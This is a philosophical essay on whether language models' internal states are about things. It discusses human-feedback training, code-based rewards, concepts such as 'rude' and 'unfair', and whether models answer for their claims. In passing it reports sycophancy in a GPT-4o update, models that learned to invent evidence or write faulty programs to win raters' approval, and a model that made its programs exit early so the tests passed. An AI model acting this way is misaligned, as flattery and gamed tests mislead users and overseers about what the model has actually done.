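In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI said one likely cause was that a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another reward that limited sycophancy.

Raters can also approve of a false answer because they think it is true. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had a few minutes to judge whether each result was correct. After RLHF the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some models had learned to invent supporting evidence, or to write faulty programs that passed the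 simple tests people tried. The models were small and the raters had little time, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

Training evidently selects for approval when approval and truth diverge. This weakens Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument less than it may seem to, because what a state must register can differ from the purpose it serves. A frog's fly-detecting state survived because it helped frogs eat and reproduce, but the state is about flies, not reproduction. Similarly, if experienced nurses compare a chatbot's answers about common rashes, the chatbot has to get the rashes right to win their approval, so training may favour states that register rashes. But if hurried raters with no medical training compare answers about a rare disease, getting the disease right may not earn the chatbot any more approval.

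The argument therefore has to be made separately for each topic. A footnote in the June 2025 draft allows for this by limiting the conclusion to domains where the preferences emphasised factual accuracy. A model that gives a sycophantic answer may also still have a state that registers the truth. Laubrock's probes showed that a model's activity can distinguish true statements from false ones even when its answers do not.

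Feedback may also give states functions that don't match our concepts. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of models' states may be partly or wholly alien to us. For example, training might keep a state because it responds to whatever raters would accept as a rash. If a description of an ink stain would fool the raters, the state's response to the stain would not be an error. The state would then have content, but not the content of our concept of a rash. Raters' approval can't make an ink stain a rash, but words like "rude" may be different, because people's reactions may help to determine whether something is rude.

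### Judgements borrowed from raters

Cojocariu argued in 2026 that human feedback would not connect a model to the world even if all the raters were honest experts with plenty of time. Functional theories of content gained their credibility from cases involving animals such as frogs. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so the world itself corrects it. But a rater reads a piece of text, compares it with what she believes, and sends the model a number. Her beliefs may be about rashes, for example, because she has seen some, while the model learns only which text satisfies people like her.

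Cojocariu finds three differences between the frog and the model. The frog is selected by its dealings with the world, while the model's training takes place in text. The frog's standard comes from its own needs, while the model's comes from the raters. Finally, the frog must survive, while the model only has to produce suitable language. He concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters instead of having its own.

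Relying on someone else's standard of success does not seem to be a problem in itself. A handler trains a sniffer dog by hiding explosives and giving the dog a treat when it finds them. The handler decides what counts as success, and the dog will not starve if it makes mistakes, but we would still say that its response is about explosives. Unlike the dog, which can smell the explosives, the chatbot never encounters a rash, so the first of Cojocariu's differences remains.

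Cojocariu develops this difference by distinguishing causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding if the fly goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but the weights won't change if the fires go out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "fresh air" soon adapts to low gravity and the lack of breathable air, while the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air.

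The example works best against a base model, or a chatbot that nobody trains any further. If the settlers rated the chatbot's answers, they would quickly discourage that suggestion, without having to write a new library of Martian books. A chatbot in use is also partly connected to the world through what people tell it. When a user's rash goes away, he will probably stop reporting it, and the chatbot's record of his condition will change. A defender of functional theories can count this as contact through an intermediary, like the walker who keeps track of curlews through his friend's reports. Cojocariu would reply that the walker has heard birds before. That is a reason to think the walker's conception of curlews is richer, but the dispute is over whether it also shows that his thoughts are about curlews in a way the chatbot's states cannot be.

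### Rewards from running code

For some tasks, developers don't need raters. They can run a program that a model has written and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way and described the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in January 2025. It rewarded the model for correct answers to maths problems, for code that passed tests and for laying out its answers in the required form. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

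If a correct program earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, and both start with equal odds, the earlier formula with β at 0.1 gives trained odds of exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the correct program. The standard comes from what happens when the code runs, not from raters' opinions, so a program that crashes fails even if everyone who reads it admires it. This answers part of Cojocariu's objection, although people still have to write the tests.

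Tests can also have gaps. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to make its programs exit before all the tests had run, so that they passed without solving the problem. A correct program and a cheating one both earn a reward of 1, so according to the formula, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the model began with a 1% chance of writing the correct program and a 5% chance of cheating, the ideal policy would still favour cheating by 5 to 1. Passing a test therefore doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, just as pleasing a rater doesn't guarantee that an answer is. But a test's result doesn't depend on how reassuring an answer sounds, and developers can often close a gap once they have found it.

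The method best supports claims about states that concern numbers or the behaviour of programs. It supports claims about rashes much less, because no program in the training loop can examine a user's calf. Developers could in principle reward a diagnosis weeks later, after a laboratory result came back. That reward would be closer to the frog's situation than one based on a rater's opinion, because the laboratory result depends on the patient's skin.

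Language models appear to have internal features that encode such things as whether a claim is factual. Researchers have mostly used these features to monitor or steer models, but Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use them as rewards in training meant to reduce hallucination. This could help with open-ended questions that no test covers. The earlier difficulty still applies, because training favours whatever the feature registers, which may not be truth. Some probes that seemed to detect truth did worse than chance on negated statements. If such a probe supplied the reward, training would favour false answers that the probe scored as true.

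### Two identical models with different histories

All these arguments assume that a model's history can affect what its states are about. Søgaard denies that history can do this in the way Butlin's distinction requires. He sorts the debate into five positions on whether models have inferential semantics (meaning that comes from relations among words) and referential semantics (words being about things), and adds a sixth.

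| Position | Do relations among words give them meaning? | Are the words about things? | Who holds it, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the structure of what the words are about | Pavlick; Søgaard in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because the model belongs to chains of word use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
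| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, because of human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière in 2023 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, in base models and chatbots, through both internal structure and outside causes | Søgaard in 2025 |

Søgaard prefers the sixth position because different words may get their reference in different ways. The structure of a model's states may be enough for colour words, while a proper name needs a chain of use that leads back to its bearer. He suspects that people who claim the first position actually hold the second, because it is hard to deny that models draw inferences from words beyond those they have memorised.

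Søgaard objects to the fifth position with a thought experiment. Suppose a base model, A, is already so good at conversation that feedback training doesn't change its weights. The resulting model, B, counts as a chatbot but has exactly the same weights as A. The fifth position implies that B's words are about things and A's are not. Now suppose people put both models online, and others copy them and copy the copies. Some of these identical files would contain a model whose words refer to rashes and others would not, which Søgaard finds absurd.

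He makes a similar point about two companies that fine-tune copies of one model, the first to make it less sexist and the second to make it socialist. By chance, they end up with identical models. Would the same sentence mean different things coming from the two models?

In the original case, a functionalist (here, someone who thinks content depends on function) can treat A and B alike by saying that neither has acquired a new function. Feedback changed nothing in B, so it probably didn't select anything. This doesn't answer the general worry, because we can suppose that two models reached the same weights by different routes.

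Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss such a case in the June 2025 draft. One model goes through pretraining and preference training. Another goes through pretraining only and, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights. They accept that some states in the first model would be about things while the matching states in the second would not. They also say that a model that happened to get the same weights from a random number generator would have no content at first, though a little further training could begin to supply some.

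This is less strange than Søgaard suggests. Two photographs of identical twins may match in every detail, but one is of Anna and the other is of her sister because of who stood in front of the camera. Copies needn't cause trouble either, since a reprint of Anna's photograph is still of Anna, and a copied model could inherit its functions in the same way. The functionalist can add that history explains why the trained model gives good answers about rashes: training kept the states that carried the right information, whereas its double gives those answers by luck.

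In the 2026 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière no longer fit neatly into the fifth position, since they think that pretraining alone can sometimes ground a model's states. The two models in their example would then differ less, because the second might owe some of its content to pretraining. The remaining difference would not affect anything either model did. Given the same input and the same random choices, they would give the same answer to every question about rashes, make the same errors and accept the same corrections. A doctor who knew this would have no reason to trust one more than the other. If having a concept is an ability, it is hard to see how one model could have an ability that the other lacked. A forger can copy every stroke of a signature without signing anything, and the functionalist has to say that the two models likewise share all their abilities except under the description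 that matters here, thinking about rashes.

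## Concepts that depend on people's reactions, such as rude and unfair

It is hard to say what would make a remark rude if nobody who heard it and understood the situation would mind it. Raters can all misdiagnose a rash, but it is less obvious that everyone could be wrong about rudeness. If people's reactions help determine what is rude, a model trained on those reactions is learning from the standard itself.

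### Verdicts that reflect and verdicts that determine

In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts that are bound up with concepts of how we respond under certain conditions. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, explains the idea with two statements of the same form:

- A thing is square if and only if it is disposed to look square to normal people in normal conditions.
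- A thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal people in normal conditions.

A tile looks square to people because it is square, and it has that shape whatever their verdicts. But a tomato may count as red because of how it looks to people with ordinary eyesight in good light, in which case their verdicts determine which things are red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces this contrast to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the acts that are pious, but disagree about whether the gods love those acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

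"Rash" is like "square" in that whether it applies doesn't depend on people's reactions. Even if good dermatologists call a mark a rash exactly when it is one, the skin would be just as inflamed if there were no dermatologists. "Rude" seems more like "red". Keeping your shoes on indoors is rude in some homes and normal in others because the people there feel differently about it.

The account needs an independent way to identify the suitable people. If they are defined as whoever is right about rudeness, the account is trivially true, and a similar account of squares or rashes would be true too.

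It also matters whether the reaction has to be justified. David Wiggins wrote in 1987 that something is good if and only if it "calls forth or makes appropriate" a certain feeling of approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that he deliberately left both possibilities open. If a rude remark is one that *causes* suitable people to take offence, surveying them could settle whether it was rude. But if it is one that makes offence *appropriate*, even a unanimous survey could be wrong, because people sometimes take offence without good reason.

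Philip Pettit explains how reactions could set a standard even if not every reaction is correct. People begin by calling things red when they look red. When they disagree, they look for a reason to discount one of the verdicts, such as bad light or colour blindness. Normal conditions are those that remain once people have resolved their disagreements this way. Similarly, someone who thought a remark rude may change her mind when she learns that the speaker and the listener are old friends who always talk like that. On this account, the reactions that set the standard are the ones people find no reason to discount when they compare them with other people's.

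The case that people's reactions settle whether a concept applies is much weaker for "unfair" than for "rude". Yates quotes Simon Blackburn's reply to the suggestion that maltreating animals would become permissible if everyone came to think so: "it just means that everyone has deteriorated". Likewise, paying women half as much for the same work would be unfair even in a country where everybody approved of it. Some philosophers respond by tying moral concepts to the reactions people actually have now, so that later changes in those reactions make no difference. Peter Railton objected that this would also rule out changes we might want to allow, such as people coming to value kinship less because they live in a very different kind of society.

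### An argument that models can learn what is rude

If "rude" is response-dependent, someone hopeful about language models can argue as follows:

1. Whether a remark is rude depends on how suitable people would react to it in suitable conditions.
2. People record such reactions in complaints, apologies, novels and advice columns, and raters supply more when they compare a chatbot's answers.
3. Training makes a base model better at predicting this text, and moves a chatbot towards answers that raters prefer.
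4. A model that also gets unfamiliar remarks right has learned what people are reacting to, not just a list of their verdicts.
5. Such a model keeps track of what makes remarks rude.

The same argument applied to rashes would show only that a model keeps track of what people call a rash. Rude remarks are also unusually accessible to a text-only model because they consist of words, although the model doesn't receive the speaker's tone of voice or facial expression.

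Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, draw the stronger conclusion that a base model grasps morality before anyone gives it feedback. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, such as impartiality and the idea that effort deserves reward. Different people and periods have linked these things in conflicting ways, and all the links together make up what fairness is in a society. They think that the whole body of written text is a good model of this, and that a base model approximates the text. In their view, human feedback training then gradually removes the moral outlooks the model has absorbed and leaves it with its developers' values.

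Pock and colleagues describe something closer to a vast collection of conceptions of fairness than to the ability to apply the concept correctly. They imagine a model that classifies helping a friend to spread fake news as acceptable, and suggest that we might treat its answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society instead of correcting it immediately. This could be a good way to study a society, but if every answer a model gives reflects some outlook in its training text, none of its answers is a mistake, and a concept that nobody can misapply is hardly a concept. They also acknowledge that cultures with strong oral traditions may be missing from the text.

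### Predicting a verdict and giving one

The fourth step of the hopeful argument is partly an empirical claim, and models do very well on one test of it. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. In 2023, each of 555 people in the United States rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked four chatbots to estimate the average rating for every case.

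GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. People could give only whole numbers, so rounding the chatbots' estimates too gives the fairest comparison. After rounding, GPT-4.5 was closer to the averages than 553 of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96%.

But the people rated how appropriate they found each behaviour, while the chatbots predicted the average rating. Suppose half the participants rate a behaviour 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so a chatbot that answers 5 makes no error and every participant is off by 3, although nobody thinks that 5 is right. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate appropriateness, they are estimating a shared norm more than stating a preference. This is plausible for belching at a job interview,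 but less so where people have different norms. Strimling and colleagues agree that a better test would ask people to predict the average as well.

Judging a remark rude is different from predicting that other people will call it rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that to call something funny is to endorse being amused by it, "not to report or predict it". Similarly, to call a remark rude is to endorse taking offence at it. An anthropologist might learn to predict exactly which remarks villagers will call rude while thinking half of them harmless.

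A defender of models can reply that we often reach a verdict by predicting other people's reactions. A colour-blind man who knows that other people would see his tie as red can judge, usually correctly, that it is red. If other people's reactions settle what is rude, a system that predicts them well has excellent grounds for a verdict. However, the chatbots in this study were asked only to estimate the average, not to give a verdict. A more revealing experiment would ask the same chatbots both what most people would say and whether those people would be right. Someone who judges for herself can answer that most people at a party would laugh at a joke, but that the joke was cruel.

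### Getting the usual cases right for the wrong reasons

A model might also match people's average verdicts on familiar cases without having learned what makes a new case rude. This worry goes back at least to Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million of people's judgements to answer descriptions of behaviour with verdicts such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". It could adjust to many changes in circumstances, but users soon found that it would approve of genocide if they added that the genocide made everybody happy.

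In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios were too similar to the model's training text. They altered a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a good deal. 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

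On the original versions, all four models' ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. On the altered versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The ratings below are averages, before and after the change:

| Original behaviour | Altered version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |
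| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win | Running on the course in order to win | −2.51, then 1.22 | −3.80, then −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |

The marathon case is the most damaging. GPT-4o-mini gave the runner who stayed on the course almost the lowest possible rating. Taking a shortcut is unfair because the other runners have to cover the whole distance, and anyone who knows this can see that staying on the course is not unfair.

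On average, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points between the two versions, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42. Llama 3.1's ratings changed by 1.18 points, and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on roughly 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25. Centaur's ratings were no closer to people's than Llama's were, so the fine-tuning had not taught it what mattered in these cases.

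These results are evidence against the fourth step for these models, all of which are now old. GPT-4o-mini was also small for its time. Some of the altered scenarios are so strange that a reader might suspect a typo, although both people and models were told that odd wording was intentional. The chatbots in Strimling's study were mostly newer and more capable, and they did well on hundreds of combinations that people rarely write about.

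All four chatbots underestimated how appropriate people find mumbling at the cinema, rating it between 1 and 2 when people's average was 4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that "mumble" usually describes a fault, but that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Someone who understands that talking in a cinema is rude because it disturbs people could work this out. Strimling and colleagues also suggest that some of the chatbots' shared errors show a limit on what anyone can learn from text. For example, GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini underestimated how appropriate people find reading in church, perhaps because the models overlooked hymn books and scripture. But GPT-5 overestimated it, so training on text does not always lead to that error.

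Another way to test whether a model responds to the right things is to add emotion to a description. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that positive emotions generally raised models' ratings of how acceptable an action was, that negative emotions lowered them, and that smaller models tended to shift more. Four people who rated 100 situations, each in three versions, did not follow this pattern. They may have treated distress as an excuse, as most of us would if a man snapped at a nurse just after hearing bad news. Four people are too few to show how people in general respond, but we would expect this difference if the models were partly responding to how unpleasant a description sounded.

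Such tests also need to allow for chance, since a chatbot can give different verdicts on identical text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a model's most common verdict from three runs as the baseline, then changes an irrelevant detail, such as the weather.

### Whose reactions count

The hopeful argument also assumes that training exposes a model to the reactions of *suitable* people. Crispin Wright's example, the verdict that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive, shows why this is hard to establish. The best judge would examine Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and give the matter her full attention. She would also have to be morally suitable, with the right principles or feelings. Nobody can say who is morally suitable without already relying on some moral views, whereas we can describe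 a suitable observer of colours by her eyesight and the lighting, without first deciding which things are red. Wright concluded that verdicts do not determine what is morally right or wrong in the way that they may determine what is red.

A company that hires raters has the same problem. If it tests applicants on what is rude and hires those who give the answers it considers right, its own views have shaped their verdicts. If it doesn't test them, it has little reason to think they are good judges. The problem is less serious for ordinary rudeness than for culpable insensitivity, because the company could look for people who know the customs of a particular place. It would still need to decide whose customs the chatbot should follow.

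Suitable conditions are hard to arrange too. Raters usually read a transcript without hearing the tone of voice, and they have no relationship with the person being addressed. They may also choose an answer because their guidelines favour it rather than because they think it polite. And they typically vote separately, whereas on Pettit's account the reactions that matter are those that people still have after discussing their disagreements. An internet forum argument about whether a guest was rude includes more of this discussion than separate votes do, even if there are many votes.

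Raters often disagree. OpenAI reported that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In Schröder and colleagues' study, the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners received an average rating of −1.35, but participants were deeply divided. The standard deviation was 2.93, and it would have been 4 if half of them had chosen −4 and half +4. Some disagreement is related to people's politics. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call insults to Black people toxic.

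In a 2011 study of 33 countries, Michele Gelfand and colleagues found that some countries allow a much wider range of behaviour than others in the same everyday situations. Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms and warn that chatbots might be less successful elsewhere. Older models provide some evidence for this. In 2023 Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu found that models trained on English text predicted the moral attitudes of English-speaking people better than they predicted moral attitudes across countries. Fine-tuning on international surveys improved the predictions for other countries but worsened those for English-speaking people.

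### Two groups and one reward score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to comment on a draft. One possible reply includes the remark "This paragraph is dull. Cut it." The other says that he might consider shortening the paragraph. Group A find the blunt remark rude and prefer the softer reply 90% of the time. Group B find the blunt remark helpful and the softer one evasive, and choose the softer reply only 20% of the time. If 60% of the raters belong to group A, the overall share who prefer the softer reply is

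0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A reward model that isn't given each rater's group will learn a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, in favour of the softer reply. The table compares this with the gap it would learn from each group alone. The last column is calculated with the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, with β at 0.1 and both replies equally likely to begin with.

| Raters | Share who prefer the softer reply | Reward gap | Odds after training |
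|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 90% | 2.20 | About 3.5 billion to 1 for the softer reply |
| Group B only | 20% | −1.39 | About 1 million to 1 for the blunt reply |
| Both | 62% | 0.49 | About 134 to 1 for the softer reply |

The combined gap describes neither group. It would be the same if all the raters slightly preferred the softer reply, so the reward model can't distinguish mild agreement from sharp disagreement. Further training then gives group B the reply they prefer less than 1% of the time. The result also depends on which raters the company hires, since training would favour the blunt reply if fewer than about 43% of them came from group A.

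For a question about rashes, combining the votes would be reasonable, because the two groups couldn't both be right and pooling many independent opinions often cancels out individual mistakes. But if "rude" is response-dependent, both groups may be right, because the remark is rude among people like A and not among people like B. The 62% then doesn't measure how rude the remark is. One group may also be unsuitable, perhaps because its members overlooked the user's request for frank criticism, but then their votes shouldn't count at all.

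A reward model's input includes the user's prompt. If the prompt asks for brutal honesty, the model can learn to score the blunt reply higher, so it averages only over differences in people's reactions that it has no information about. A base model may keep more of the disagreement, since it can continue a story set among A's friends differently from one set among B's. This supports Pock and colleagues' complaint that feedback training narrows a model's moral range. But a base model also preserves the reactions of bigots, and Pock and colleagues accept that the injustice recorded in its training text is a reason for some alignment. Deciding which reactions to remove requires moral views, as we would expect from Wright's argument.

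### Whether a judge of rudeness must be able to take offence

Some philosophers think models lack something more basic than good raters. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, argues that people discover the particular ways in which things are charming, banal or repellent by being moved by them. Without the right feelings, he says, we are "aspect-blind", and the world seems more neutral than it is. He compares these values to a particular shade of red, which we need to see before we can make many judgements about it. Johnston had earlier regarded such values as mere dispositions to cause feelings in us, but by 2001 he thought that they exist whether or not we feel anything, and that feelings reveal them.

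If Johnston is right, a system without feelings could learn that people find a remark insulting, but not the precise way it stings. This limitation is serious but narrower than it may appear, because his claim is about highly specific values that mostly have no names, and "rude" is a general word that covers many of them. He also allows that a cool appraisal is sometimes the appropriate response, so a good judge need not be upset every time.

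He suggests that detailed praise shows that someone has really looked and noticed such values, whereas praise that only repeats what admirers generally say is unconvincing. This test works fairly well for people but much less well for chatbots, which have learned from a great deal of detailed praise. A chatbot might explain exactly why a compliment was patronising by combining what people have written about similar compliments, so the detail alone would not show whether it had felt anything.

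There is some evidence that people with unusually little concern for others can still recognise moral wrongs. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prison inmates which acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them and which were wrong only by convention. The inmates' total scores for psychopathy, which involves a lack of empathy and guilt, did not predict how well they did. But psychopaths can resent what others do to them, so they have some experience of being wronged, which a system with no feelings would lack.

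Another difficulty for the view that feeling must come first is that the feeling may already contain the concept. In 1939 W. D. Ross objected to defining goodness in terms of admiration, because to admire something is partly to think it good. Likewise, being offended by a remark seems to involve thinking it was rude, or something close to that. Wiggins accepted this kind of circularity but thought a circular account could still be informative. Wright took the relevant responses to be judgements instead of feelings, partly because he thought mere feelings were too simple for this role. On his version, a system that could judge would not be excluded from having these concepts just because it felt nothing.

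A chatbot without feelings might therefore be like the colour-blind man with his tie. He can be right or wrong in thinking that the tie is red, but how it looks to him does not help determine what counts as red. Similarly, the chatbot could apply "rude" by a standard that people's reactions set, without having any reactions of its own that help set it.

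## Whether a model can be answerable for what it says

If a chatbot calls a joke rude and the user explains that his friends enjoy that sort of joke, the chatbot may take its verdict back. Such exchanges are central to Brandom's account of concepts, in which speakers have to answer for their claims and for what follows from them. Since 2023, philosophers have disagreed about whether a language model can be answerable for what it says. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* separates this question from whether a model's words refer, because they could refer while its claims were false or unstable.

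### The case for counting models in

Ryan Simonelli argues most directly for models in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026). He follows Brandom in distinguishing sapience, the ability to understand concepts, from sentience, which is conscious awareness. His argument is roughly this:

1. To have a concept is to master the inferential role of a word, that is, what follows from applying it, what supports applying it and what applying it rules out.
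2. Training on text can in principle be enough for mastering these roles.
3. So a model that has learned only from text could in principle have any concept that words express.
4. Mastering a role doesn't require feeling anything, so the model could understand what it wrote without being sentient.

The first step is easier to accept for "uncle" than for "rash". Sellars and Brandom both include reports of what people see in their accounts, and anyone who thinks such reports are part of what "rash" means will want more than inferences. Marchettoni (2025) also uses Brandom's theory to defend AI systems. Marchettoni argues that a system can have a place in what Sellars called the space of reasons if it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs, and that the complexity of neural networks does not prevent this.

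Chatbots at least make the right kinds of conversational move. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) describes three abilities that let people coordinate through language: responding appropriately to what someone says, repairing misunderstandings and correcting mistakes. For example, a chatbot asked what Paris is known for will mention the Eiffel Tower. If the user explains that she meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and tells her about the replica tower with a cowboy hat. She can challenge this answer too, or rely on it to plan a trip. A base model, however, might continue the same exchange by writing the user's next message as well as the reply, so it isn't clear which claims would be its own.

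A weaker condition, discussed earlier with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would make it easier to argue that models have concepts. It requires only that third parties be able to assess how a concept is used. Beckmann and Queloz credit it to Ulf Hlobil and think models plausibly meet it, both in training and in use. But people assess thermometers too. If one reads 40°C in a cool room, we say it is wrong without crediting it with the concept of temperature. Hlobil's condition may explain where a standard of correctness comes from, but a system could meet it without being able to use a concept in many different thoughts.

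### Truth as agreement

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains meaning through relations among claims instead of links between words and things. In their example, "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", a language model can use attention to connect "it" with "that pig" without seeing a pig. Only people's text and ratings connect such a model to the world, and people can change both. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, the model would probably come to say the same.

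Arai and Tsugawa conclude that truth for a chatbot can't consist in matching the facts. When a chatbot says a claim is true, it is only expressing its commitment to the claim. Whether the claim is correct depends on the practice that people and chatbots share, in which human feedback sets the standard. Raters prefer one answer to another, and a negative rating acts as a sanction. Some developers have models rate one another's answers, and the practice can then continue without people.

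This consensus account has trouble with shared mistakes. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred the false answer that a rash would clear up by itself. Their agreement might explain why a chatbot gave that answer, but the rash would still need treatment. Brandom himself denies that scorekeepers can make a claim true by agreeing on it. Arai and Tsugawa's own description of the apple case also raises a problem for the account, because they say people can distort the truths about the world that reach a model. If truth were only agreement, changing the agreement would change the truth, not distort it.

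### Following a rule or matching a pattern

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends an article that uses Brandom's theory to reach the opposite verdict. The argument, as Sambrotta presents it, has these steps:

1. To understand a claim, one must follow the rules that determine what it implies and what it excludes.
2. Following a rule is more than behaving as the rule requires. The rule must bind the follower, so that others can hold her to it.
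3. People learn such rules from others who correct them, and who treat them as having committed themselves by what they said.
4. Training on text, even with human feedback, teaches a model only statistical patterns in the use of words.
5. A model therefore conforms to rules of inference without following them, and what it produces are simulations of assertions.

The fourth step assumes that a model which learns by statistical means can learn nothing but statistics. Millière and Buckner's objection to redescribing models as mere token predictors applies here too, since one could equally say that a child's brain learns only which nerve signals tend to follow which. Arai and Tsugawa also suggest that people inside a practice see one another following rules where an outside observer sees only dispositions, and that both may be describing the same behaviour. If so, describing a model in terms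 of probabilities doesn't settle whether it follows rules.

The third step poses a more serious difficulty for models. A rater who prefers one anonymous answer to another helps train the model, but is not holding anyone to what they said. A user who protests "But you told me it was ringworm!" is holding the model to what it said, but her protest leaves its weights unchanged and can affect it only until the conversation ends. A parent who corrects a child holds the child to what she said and may also teach her something lasting.

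Followers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether using words well is enough. *Alone Together* (Beran, 2026) reports that Gubelmann argued in 2023 that models did not yet understand language but could in principle master it, because mastery consists in use. Ground cautioned in 2024 that we may need to distinguish "use" from "usage". A shopkeeper who says "five apples" while counting them out is using the words, whereas a dictionary's collection of quotations records their usage, and a sceptic may say that a model knows only usage. Williams argued in 2025 that when people relate to a chatbot as a person, their attitude is parasitic on their attitude towards other people.

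Beran describes his own attempts to get ChatGPT to recommend songs with a mood he called "melancholic euphoria", which he heard in a song by the band Stereolab. The chatbot wrote fluently about "dreamy" and "ethereal" music, but most of its suggestions didn't capture that mood. Beran doesn't conclude that it lacked understanding, since a mood he could barely describe might be too private for anyone to grasp from his words. He thinks friends get past such gaps by trusting each other and making leaps of faith, and that our present conversations with chatbots don't rest on this kind of trust. He locates the difference in people's attitudes towards chatbots and makes no claim about whether chatbots have minds.

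### A withdrawn claim and what rested on it

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has a ring-shaped rash. The chatbot replies that every ring-shaped rash is ringworm, a fungal infection, so hers must be ringworm and an antifungal cream will clear it up. She points out that Lyme disease can also cause a ring-shaped rash, and that antifungal cream doesn't treat Lyme. The chatbot admits that not every ring-shaped rash is ringworm. She then asks how often she should apply the cream.

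A scorekeeper in Brandom's sense would record the conversation like this:

| Point in the conversation | What the chatbot is committed to | What it is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| After its first answer | Every ring-shaped rash is ringworm; hers is ringworm; antifungal cream treats ringworm; the cream will clear up her rash | All four claims, until someone challenges them |
| After she mentions Lyme disease | The same four claims | Only that antifungal cream treats ringworm |
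| After it withdraws the general claim | That hers is ringworm; that antifungal cream treats ringworm; that the cream will clear up her rash | Only that antifungal cream treats ringworm |
| If it answers "Twice a day" | The same three claims, and that she should use the cream twice a day | Only that antifungal cream treats ringworm |
| If it answers that it no longer knows whether the cream will help | That antifungal cream treats ringworm | That claim |

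After the apology, the chatbot is still committed to a diagnosis without grounds. The diagnosis may still be true, because the counterexample only removed the reason for it. If the user had also mentioned that her cat was losing its fur in patches, that would be another reason to suspect ringworm, since people can catch it from cats. To keep the score correctly, the chatbot has to track which of its claims depended on the one it has withdrawn.

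A chatbot that accepted the consequences of withdrawing its claim that her rash is ringworm would say that the antifungal cream may be the wrong treatment, and might ask whether a tick has bitten her. It would still say that antifungal cream treats ringworm, because nothing she said counts against that. If she later asked about her daughter's ring-shaped rash, it would not assume ringworm again. It would return to its original claim only if it could give a new reason. One sensible answer about the cream would be weak evidence of all this, because text about rashes contains many such answers that the model could repeat. Testing the model on claims it is unlikely to have seen anyone connect before would give better evidence.

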